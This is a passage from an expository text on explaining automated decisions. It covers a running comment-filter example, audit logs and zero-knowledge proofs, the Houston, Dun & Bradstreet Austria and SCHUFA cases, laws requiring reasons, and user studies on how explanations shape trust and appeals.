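Even if all eight lines are true, the author may not learn from them that "Welsh" produced the score. But the lines can help with other kinds of mistake. Suppose the preparation program failed to remove quoted text, and somebody replied "The choir sings tonight" beneath a quotation of "You idiots". The filter would score the two together and remove the reply. A highlight on "idiots" would correctly identify the cause of the score, but only the account of data preparation would show that somebody else had written the word.

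For the toy filter, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 has the same effect, but a real filter's scores cover the whole range. If 3% of a site's comments score between 0.5 and 0.6, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 restores all of them without any change to the model.

"A moderator reviewed this removal" doesn't say enough about human involvement. A moderator who approves 600 removals an hour has, on average, six seconds for each. The author of a removed comment would want to know how long the review took, what the moderator saw, and whether the moderator had the power to overrule the filter.

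### Explaining the process and explaining the outcome

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes two kinds of explanation an organisation may have to give. A *process-based* explanation shows that the organisation designed and ran the system properly, for instance how it checked the training data and who was responsible for testing. An *outcome-based* explanation clarifies a particular result in plain language. If a person used the system's output to make a decision, the explanation also covers how they made it.

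Process-based and outcome-based explanations can cover the same subject. For data, the process-based part covers where the training examples came from, and the outcome-based part covers which facts about this person the system used. Most of the table above is outcome-based, but it is not a complete outcome-based explanation in the ICO's sense, because it doesn't give the reasons for the score. The site also needs a local explanation to give those reasons.

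An organisation can give a good procedural explanation and a poor explanation of an individual decision, or the reverse. A site could document every test of release 4.2 and still be unable to tell the choir's author why the filter removed the comment. It could also explain that removal perfectly without ever having tested the filter on comments about Wales.

### Making the account checkable

The organisation whose decision is in dispute usually writes the procedural explanation, so the other side needs a way to check it. Records made at the time of the decision are better evidence than a description written after a complaint. The basic record is a log, which stores each input, score and action with the time.

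Whoever keeps a log can also edit it. One protection is to store in each entry a *hash* of the entry before it. A hash is a short string that a program computes from the entry's text, and changing even one character of the text produces a completely different hash. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. The site could still hide the change by recomputing all the later hashes, unless an outsider such as an auditor holds a copy of a recent one.

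Hashes also identify model versions. A developer could replace the model file behind a name like "Release 4.2" without changing the name. If the log contains the file's hash, an auditor can confirm that the file the site hands over is the one that scored the comment.

The auditor can then try to reproduce the decision using the input, the preparation program and the model file. If "Welsh choir sings tonight" scores 0.9 again, the stored procedure accounts for the score. If it scores 0.1, something is missing from the record or the site made the decision in some other way. Reproduction is harder for systems that draw on changing data. A credit bureau that keeps only today's file on a customer cannot recompute last year's score. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the operator must also store the random choices. Large networks can also give slightly different numbers on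 different hardware because of rounding, but this changes the decision only if the threshold falls between the two results.

### Proving that a rule was followed without revealing it

All this requires somebody to see the model, and companies often refuse access. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), written by computer scientists and lawyers, describes a way around this refusal that uses two tools from cryptography.

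The first is a *commitment*. Before making any decisions, the site takes its rule f and a long random number r and publishes

c = H(f, r)

where H is a hash function. Nobody can work out the rule from c, but the site can no longer switch to a different rule, because it couldn't find another one that gives the same c.

The second tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*. When the site gives a comment x the score y, it also produces a proof that some rule f and number r exist for which H(f, r) = c and f(x) = y. A program rewrites the whole calculation as a large set of equations, then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any of the equations were false. It masks the answers so that they reveal nothing else about f. The commenter, or their software, can check the proof without seeing the rule.

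This establishes what Kroll and colleagues call *procedural regularity*, meaning that the site fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone. A site that used a stricter filter on one troublesome user could not produce the proof.

The comment filter would still pass, because it applies its rule about "Welsh" to everybody and the rule was in place before anyone complained. The proof also doesn't show that the inputs were true, so a credit score computed from somebody else's debts would pass too. The same technique can prove statements about the rule itself. If the site tried to prove that adding "Welsh" to a harmless comment never changes the comment's score, it would fail, because the statement is false. But somebody has to think of asking for that proof. Producing a proof also takes far more computation than running the rule, which is a serious obstacle for large networks.

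### When the log contains the reasons

How much a log explains depends on the kind of program that produced it. Suppose a programmer writes the comment filter as three rules, which the computer tries in order:

1. If the comment contains an insult, output 0.9.
2. Otherwise, if it contains "Welsh", output 0.9.
3. Otherwise, output 0.1.

For "Welsh choir sings tonight", the log shows that rule 1 did not apply and rule 2 did. This fully explains the score, because the system produces it by following the rules. Some early expert systems worked this way. When a doctor asked about advice from MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, the program could display the rules it had used.

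Even such a trace can leave out a cause. For "Welsh idiots", rule 1 applies and the computer stops, so "Welsh" does not appear in the log. If the programmer swapped the first two rules, every score would stay the same, but the log would list "Welsh" as the reason and leave out the insult. The trace accurately records what the program did, but it still misses one of two redundant causes, as deletion tests do.

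If a neural network computes the same scores, a complete log lists every multiplication and addition. Each line is correct, and an auditor could use the log to reproduce the score exactly, but none of the lines is a reason that a person could dispute. Finding out that "Welsh" mattered still takes an intervention. Similarly, an AI agent's log may show that the agent opened a web page before answering, but not whether the page affected the answer.

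### The Houston teachers

The Houston school district in Texas rated its teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which compare the test progress of a teacher's pupils with what a statistical model predicts. The software company SAS computed the scores and treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, so nobody outside the company could check a score. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs, and several teachers and their union sued.

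In May 2017 a federal judge let the case go forward on one ground, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, and rejected the others. The teachers had some general information about the method, but neither they nor their expert could recompute their scores. The judge pointed out that a typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong. The district did not check the scores itself, and it told teachers that it could not correct one score in isolation. The model compared all the teachers, so a correction meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

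The judge reasoned that if a public body bases dismissals on a secret calculation that employees can't check, the remedy is to stop the practice and keep the calculation secret, so he did not order SAS to disclose it. In the settlement that autumn, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores for as long as the teachers could not verify the scores.

The teachers complained that they could not find out whether their scores were wrong, and nobody had to prove that any particular score was. Better wording in the district's explanations would not have helped them. A zero-knowledge proof might have helped a little by showing that SAS had applied the same formula to everyone, but it would not have caught a typing mistake in the data.

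### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision is made, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of 27 February 2025.

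A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which the court considered insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet then provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

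CK challenged that decision before an administrative court in Vienna. The court found that the information CK had received, including a score, showed her credit standing as very good, although the profile behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy. It therefore asked whether the right to information includes a way of checking that the information is accurate. Otherwise, it feared, a company could send out incorrect explanations and the right would be worthless.

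The Vienna court had also appointed an expert, who thought the company should give CK the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert thought the company should also give her a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

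The CJEU instead held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. A full log of a neural network's calculations would therefore also be insufficient. The company must still give an explanation when the mechanism is complex. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell people how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

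The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. CK's letter described equal weights and a good score, and may have accurately described some calculation, but not the one that lost her the contract. The CJEU held that she was entitled to see the profile the phone operator had used. If the result in that profile differed from the one in her letter, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference and how it had reached the result the operator used.

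The judgment is weaker on verification. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or describe how CK could test the new explanation. She noticed the mismatch only because a good score did not fit with a refusal. If the company had sent her a poor score with the wrong reasons, nothing in the letter would have looked odd.

There is also some doubt about how much the company must explain. In the English text of the judgment, the person has to be able to understand which personal data the company used. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release isn't binding, but the judgment elsewhere requires an explanation of the result, and a list of data would hardly provide one without some account of their effect.

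The CJEU held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also held that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access wherever access would endanger a trade secret. As the Vienna court had hoped, a judge who has the real method can compare it with the explanation, even if the customer never sees the method.

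### The SCHUFA rulings

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) applied these principles on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people by its own count, as reported in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) by vzbv, the German federation of consumer organisations. A bank or phone company asks SCHUFA for a score and then makes its own decision, so each side used to refer unhappy customers to the other. The CJEU had dealt with part of this problem in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the score largely determines whether the customer gets a contract.

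The four claimants had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the letters, based on the written judgments. Each letter listed the scores that SCHUFA had sent to businesses over the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit applications or the length of the person's credit history. It did not explain how SCHUFA had calculated or combined those ratings. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to provide more information.

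SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases go back to the Dresden court, but the reasoning is less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. Where a score actually determined whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It cannot refuse just by calling the method a business secret. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the 2023 letters would be inadequate in such cases. The Dresden court must decide how detailed the explanation has to be.

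SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had not established that the scores were decisive. The BGH made it easier for claimants to show this. If SCHUFA sent a score to a business and the business turned the customer down soon afterwards, courts are to presume that the score was the reason. Rijo notes that the BGH named six appeal courts that had demanded too much of claimants.

One event following another is weak evidence that the first caused the second. The bank may have refused because of the customer's income, and the refusal would still have come after the score. The presumption is a sensible rule about who has to produce evidence, because customers cannot see how a bank made its decision. SCHUFA may not be able to either, so in practice it will need the bank's help to rebut the presumption.

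Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), welcomes the presumption but objects to the condition attached to it. People who merely want to know how SCHUFA rates them have no right to the deeper explanation until they have lost out on a loan or a flat. In her view, this reduces a right to control one's data to a way to limit damage afterwards. She has a point about timing, since it is most useful to learn of an error in the weighting before applying for a mortgage. Still, the condition follows from the wording of the GDPR, which ties the duty to explain to automated decisions, and a score that nobody has acted on is hard to describe as a decision.

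The BGH also questioned whether the right covers SCHUFA's *base score*, since SCHUFA computes it only for consumers. According to the regional court judgment LG Bayreuth (2025), SCHUFA adjusts the base score up or down for each industry. Lecture slides by Blasek (2025) give an example with a base score of 99.62% and separate scores of 9,955 for banks and 9,988 for mail-order firms. An explanation of the base score would therefore describe a number that no bank had used, which was also the difficulty with CK's letter in Austria.

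SCHUFA's model determines whether it can state the exact weight of each data type. Blasek mentions logistic regression as an example of an accepted method. Logistic regression adds up weighted features before converting the total into a probability, so each data type makes a definite contribution relative to a stated baseline. A model whose features interact strongly has no such fixed contributions.

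SCHUFA began replacing its old model in spring 2026 with a score based on twelve published criteria, but vzbv's report covers complaints about how transparent and comprehensible the new score is. Section 37a, a new provision on scoring in the German data protection act, took effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, supported the provision's aim of legal certainty but argued that the February 2026 draft failed to achieve it. It objected in particular to a ban without exceptions on using address data.

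### Other duties to give reasons

Several other laws require explanations of particular kinds of decision.

| Law | Decision | What the person must receive | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | The procedure and principles actually applied | In force since 2018 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18 | Consumer credit, where the assessment uses automated processing | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing | National rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
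| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Removal or restriction of a user's content | The facts, the rule broken, the use of automated means, and the routes of appeal | In force since February 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions that use certain high-risk AI systems | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Original date 2 August 2026; effect uncertain |
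| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons | In force for decades |

The Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers more protection than the GDPR. They can ask for a person to intervene, give their own view and have the lender review the decision. These rights apply even when the decision is not *solely* automated, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve each refusal. The directive is implemented through national legislation, and the German legislature dealt with section 37a in its bill to implement the directive.

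Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, and only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including most credit scoring of individuals. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems, in some cases to December 2027, without changing the date of Article 86. It is therefore uncertain how much effect Article 86 can have before the other rules apply. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 can rely more safely on the GDPR and the rules on consumer credit.

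The Digital Services Act applies to the comment filter if the site counts as a hosting service. The site must tell the author of "Welsh choir sings tonight" which of its terms the comment broke and why, and whether it used automated means. A person who had to explain why that comment is an insult would notice the mistake. But if a program fills in a standard sentence about insults for every removal, the mistake can go unnoticed.

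American lenders have to be more specific. Under Regulation B, they cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score. The official commentary requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender that uses a points system may choose as its reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average of applicants who only just passed or the average of all applicants.

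| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 30 | 34 |

In this invented example, the applicant is 15 points short on address and 10 short on debts compared with applicants who just passed, so the main reason is the address. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 8 and 14, so the main reason is the debts. Both answers are accurate and comply with the rule. Lenders may list several reasons, and a careful lender would give both. The choice of baseline affects a lender's letter the same way it affects a highlight, and the applicant usually learns no more about that choice than a moderator does.

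### Whether the law requires a faithful explanation

Two of these laws in effect require explanations to be faithful. Describing a procedure that the company did not apply breaches the GDPR as the CJEU interprets it, and giving a reason that played no part in the score breaches Regulation B. The AI Act's phrase "main elements of the decision" could be read in a similar way, but no court has settled the question. The Digital Services Act deals mostly with whether the content broke a rule, though the site must also tell the content's author what facts it relied on.

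None of the laws in the table requires an organisation to test its explanation by changing an input and running the system again. A lender could take its reasons from an attribution method that fails every test in the earlier sections, and no inspector would ask for test results. This hardly matters for a points system, because the points are the real contributions, but it matters a good deal for a neural network, where a company might sincerely but wrongly believe that it was describing the principles "actually applied".

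Data protection authorities have the means to run such tests, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets them demand all the information they need for their work. An authority could change the factor that the company says decided the case and check whether the result changes. It could then do the same with a factor that the explanation left out. To test a credit score, the authority would need the model and the customer's data as they stood when the score was calculated. It would also have to take care to avoid combinations of inputs that no real customer has.

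The CJEU came closest to requiring a test when it suggested that a company could explain a score by saying how different data, such as a different income, would have changed it. To say this correctly, the company has to calculate the score with the different data. But the Court left the Vienna court to decide whether to accept this form of explanation, and a company may choose another.

### Justification instead of explanation

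Some writers, including Górski, think the law should put justification ahead of explanation. An explanation describes what produced a decision, whereas a justification gives reasons the decision is right under the rules that apply to it.

This view has much to recommend it. People who object to a decision mostly want to know whether it was right, which even a perfect account of a network's calculations doesn't settle. Courts ask a judge for reasons that another court can examine on their merits, not for the psychological causes of the verdict. A company that had to justify each refusal of credit would have to show that its criteria were relevant and its data correct, whatever model it used. If it could not, it would lose, and nobody would need to interpret the network. The approach also removes the temptation to present a doubtful attribution as the cause. It works well for the choir comment,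 because the site has no justification to offer and must restore the comment.

Someone can write a justification for a decision that was made on different grounds. Suppose a site with thousands of suspect comments removes only those its filter scores highest, and the filter scores insults higher when they appear alongside "Welsh". Each removal is justified, because each comment contains an insult. But the site treats people who mention Wales more strictly than everyone else, and justifying each removal separately will not reveal this. Discrimination law often depends on the actual reason for a decision, so a dismissal that an employer could have defended may still be unlawful if the employee's race was part of that reason.

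The comparison with judges is also weak because an auditor can rerun a model with a changed input and see whether the output changes. Courts accept a judge's stated reasons partly because nobody can rerun a trial with a different defendant. Since a model can be checked this way, there is less excuse for relying on stated reasons that may have had nothing to do with its decision.

A justification also depends on facts about the procedure. Dun & Bradstreet could have defended equal weighting as fair, but that defence would have been irrelevant if the company had not used equal weighting to rate CK.

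## User-oriented explanations and their effect on judgement

Other people besides the author of a removed comment may need the removal explained, and an explanation that suits one person may not help another. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a semi-autonomous car that does not slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know immediately that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. To find the fault afterwards, an engineer needs a detailed record of how the car's systems reached their decision, but that much detail would overwhelm the driver.

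### One removal, four readers

The filter's removal of "Welsh choir sings tonight" leaves different readers with different decisions to make.

| Reader | Decision to make | Useful content |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to repair | The words that changed the score, and how often the same thing happens |
| Moderator | Whether to restore the comment | The comment, the site's rule, and the words that raised the score |
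| Author | Whether to object | The reason for the removal, any human involvement, and the route of appeal |
| Regulator | Whether the site treats people fairly | Error rates for comments that mention different groups, with records to support them |

The developer's explanation might read:

> Release 4.2 gave "Welsh choir sings tonight" a score of 0.9. Deleting "Welsh" lowers the score to 0.1, but deleting any other single word leaves it at 0.9. "Welsh" has the same effect in every comment we tried, and 1% of this month's comments contain the word without an insult.

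The author's might read:

> Our automatic filter for insults removed your comment without anyone reading it first. The filter reacted to the word "Welsh", which our rules allow. It does this to everyone who uses the word. If you object within 14 days, a moderator will look at your comment.

Both texts name the same cause, so both are faithful, although the second leaves out the score and adds what the filter is for, which the developer already knows. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people affected by a decision need this "intentional" information about a system's purpose and use as well as "mechanistic" information about how it weighs its inputs. The author can see from the first sentence that the removal did not serve the filter's purpose.

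The site could instead write, "We removed your comment because our systems found language that may upset other readers." This is shorter and more polite, and many commenters would accept it. But only its tone suits them, because it leaves out the one fact that would help them object.

### Contrast and selection

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2019) reviews research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. People usually ask *contrastive* questions about why one thing happened rather than another. They also expect a *selected* answer, which gives one or two causes out of many. They tend to select causes that are unusual or break a rule.

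A contrast can make a short answer complete. If someone asks why the filter removed "Welsh choir sings tonight" but kept "The choir sings tonight", the comments differ only in their first word, so "Welsh" is the whole answer. A contrast fails when it rests on a false assumption. A moderator might ask why the filter removed "Welsh idiots" when it keeps harmless comments about Wales. In fact, the filter removes those too, so "because of 'idiots'" is a plausible answer but a misleading one.

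Selection causes more trouble. In the "Welsh idiots" example, the output has two causes, and only the insult breaks a rule. If Miller is right about what people select, most would choose "idiots", and would prefer an explanation that gives only this word to one that also mentions an apparently irrelevant nationality. The shorter explanation is more plausible because it leaves out the nationality, which would have exposed the fault.

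Every readable explanation of a large model has to leave out some factors, but it can indicate that it has done so. For example, "The word 'idiots' was enough for removal, and so was another word in this comment" is still short, and it would make a careful moderator ask what the other word was.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips and colleagues) in 2021. The first principle is that a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs. The second is that an explanation should be *meaningful*, or understandable to its intended readers. The third, *explanation accuracy*, is that an explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced the output. The fourth, *knowledge limits*, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough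 confidence in its output.

NIST's third principle, explanation accuracy, is close to faithfulness. "Meaningful" differs slightly from "plausible", since a reader can understand an explanation and still not believe it. Whether an explanation is meaningful depends on the reader, but its accuracy does not. The site can therefore write different explanations for the developer and the author, but it should check both against the same facts about the filter. NIST also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision it explains.

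### Whether formulas and highlights help people catch errors

An experiment on how explanations affect judgement has to include wrong outputs. If a system is right 95% of the time, an explanation that persuades people to accept every output will improve their results. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see the model's formula, which used either two or eight features, and others saw only its prediction. People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting what the model would do, so they had understood it, but they didn't follow the model more closely when that would have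 been useful. When the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment, people who could see a formula were less likely to correct the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information distracted them from the apartment's odd features.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI system about as accurate as they were. People judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They did better with the system's help than without it, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

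In a study for the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased, for example by giving a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw highlights on the X-ray. For a biased model, these could fall on something unrelated to the illness, such as bone density, which is a clue to age.

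| Help from the model | Change in diagnostic accuracy (73.0% without help) |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with highlights | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with highlights | −9.1 points |

The highlights recovered only about two of the eleven points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though they should have exposed the bias. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that an AI model could be biased in this way. A highlight on a false cause helps only readers who recognise that the cause is false, as in the planted-cause tests of explanation methods.

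### Explanations from language models

Language models supply arguments in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a coloured X-ray. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked five groups of 25 high school graduates to judge whether the model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

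| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning texts persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a more favourable view of the reasoning texts. *False trust*, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong (the last column of the table), was highest for people who saw no explanation. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points but of right answers by about 14. The full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged,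 and participants who read it judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as those who read arguments for and against.

The arguments for and against gave the best results on wrong answers, but the evidence is weak because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. If the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of seven points between two equally good groups about 30% of the time.

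The ratings of helpfulness differed far more. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, the highest share for any type of explanation, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written these after R1 had already answered. The reasoning texts were the only explanations R1 had written while working towards its answer, and they received the lowest share, 56.5%.

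When participants found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Palod and colleagues warn against crediting the unhelpful reasoning for this higher accuracy, since most of it accompanied wrong answers, which participants were correct to reject.

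*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of an explanation depends on the task. In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer after each. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap based on occlusion.

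| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not make them more accurate. In a second experiment with similar puzzles, 100 people worked in five groups, and the AI was wrong on four puzzles out of ten. When the AI was wrong, people who read a language model's explanation found the right solution 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. With 20 people in each group, the differences in how often people recovered from the AI's errors just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

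The third experiment used LSAT questions with 80 new participants, and the AI was again right 60% of the time. Here the explanations helped a great deal.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
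| The language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the people who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. They accepted more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones, so the explanations had not simply made them trust the AI more. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier study, in which explanations had not improved accuracy. These explanations also worked much less well here than the language model's, which suggests that the two studies reached different conclusions partly because they used different explanations. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

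### Empty and misleading explanations

An explanation can influence people even if it has no content. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. With a real reason, being in a rush, 94% agreed. With "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses a photocopier, 93% agreed. When the person had 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one, so people seem to examine a reason more closely when more is at stake.

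Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that empty explanations in a nutrition app produced about as much trust among users as real ones. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others in which people who saw a language model's responses one at a time considered those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. Most people who receive a decision see only one explanation, so they have nothing to compare it with.

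A surrogate that matches a model's outputs using different features, as in the COMPAS dispute, can also lead people to trust the model. For *How Do I Fool You?* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail model that used race and gender, then wrote rules that imitated it using correlated features. People familiar with bail decisions were far more willing to trust the same model after reading rules that omitted race and gender than after reading rules that included them.

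### Trust and appeals in court

People who lose a court case usually cannot test an explanation of the ruling, but the explanation may still affect whether they appeal. Marius Claudy of University College Dublin and researchers at Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked, the second was told how it had reached its recommendation in their case, and the third received no explanation. The press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (ResponseSource, 10 November 2026) gives the results on seven-point scales.

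Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the process explanation and to 4.33 with the outcome explanation, both still above the scale's midpoint of 4.

The researchers attribute the rise in trust to a stronger sense that the procedure was fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This is a benefit, because people have good reason to want respect from a court. The finding also means that much of the effect did not depend on whether the explanation was true. Participants couldn't check it, and the same words would presumably have worked as well if they had been false.

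Other research supports the link between perceived fairness and acceptance. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* surveyed 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases, which did not involve AI. Those who felt more fairly treated trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome (a standardised coefficient of −0.45, where 0 means no relationship). These are correlations, and people who accept their sentence may also remember the hearing as fairer. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but the gap narrowed when the AI's rulings were easier to interpret. The effect of explanations is limited, however. In an online experiment with 929 people on how AI systems allocate resources, Pfeuffer found that a favourable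 outcome predicted trust and perceived fairness better than any other single factor.

Whether a fall in appeals is a good sign depends on who stops appealing. On the site with 100,000 comments, the filter rightly removes 10,000 insulting comments and wrongly removes 1,000 that only mention "Welsh". Suppose half of the commenters in each group appeal if they receive no explanation. The site then tries two kinds of explanation, one that gives the true reason and one that is a courteous message about how carefully the site developed its filter.

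| Appeals from | No explanation | True reason | Courteous message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 insulting comments | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 wrongly removed comments | 500 | 900 | 150 |
| Total | 5,500 | 1,900 | 1,650 |

In this invented example, both explanations cut appeals by about two-thirds. When people see the true reason, most of those with no case give up and those with a case learn that they have one, so moderators can restore 900 wrongly removed comments instead of 500. After the courteous message, they would restore only 150. A site that looked only at the total number of appeals would prefer the courteous message, and might take the low number as evidence that its filter had improved.

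Claudy and colleagues' result corresponds to the bottom row of the table. It shows that the intention to appeal fell overall, but not whether it fell more among people whose ruling was right. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants a ruling with a clear mistake and see whether the explanation made them more or less likely to object. Courts and companies can run a similar check by reviewing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. If the sample contains many mistakes, people are accepting decisions they should appeal.

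Few organisations seem to collect this kind of evidence. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the justice system, found that evaluations cover efficiency and task performance well, but cover fairness, comprehension and procedural legitimacy too little. Such an evaluation could easily count a fall in appeals as an efficiency gain.

### Explanations that let the reader check the answer

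*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations seldom improve decisions because they seldom help people verify the AI's answer. Cohen and colleagues' results fit this argument. A person who reads an argument about an LSAT question has the question on the same page and can look for a step that doesn't follow. A heatmap on a visual puzzle shows where the model looked, but this does little to help a person decide whether the model's answer completes the pattern.

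In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) directly varied how hard it was to check an AI's advice. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with the AI's help. In hard mazes, showing participants the AI's proposed path made them less likely to accept a wrong exit, because seeing that a path crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze.

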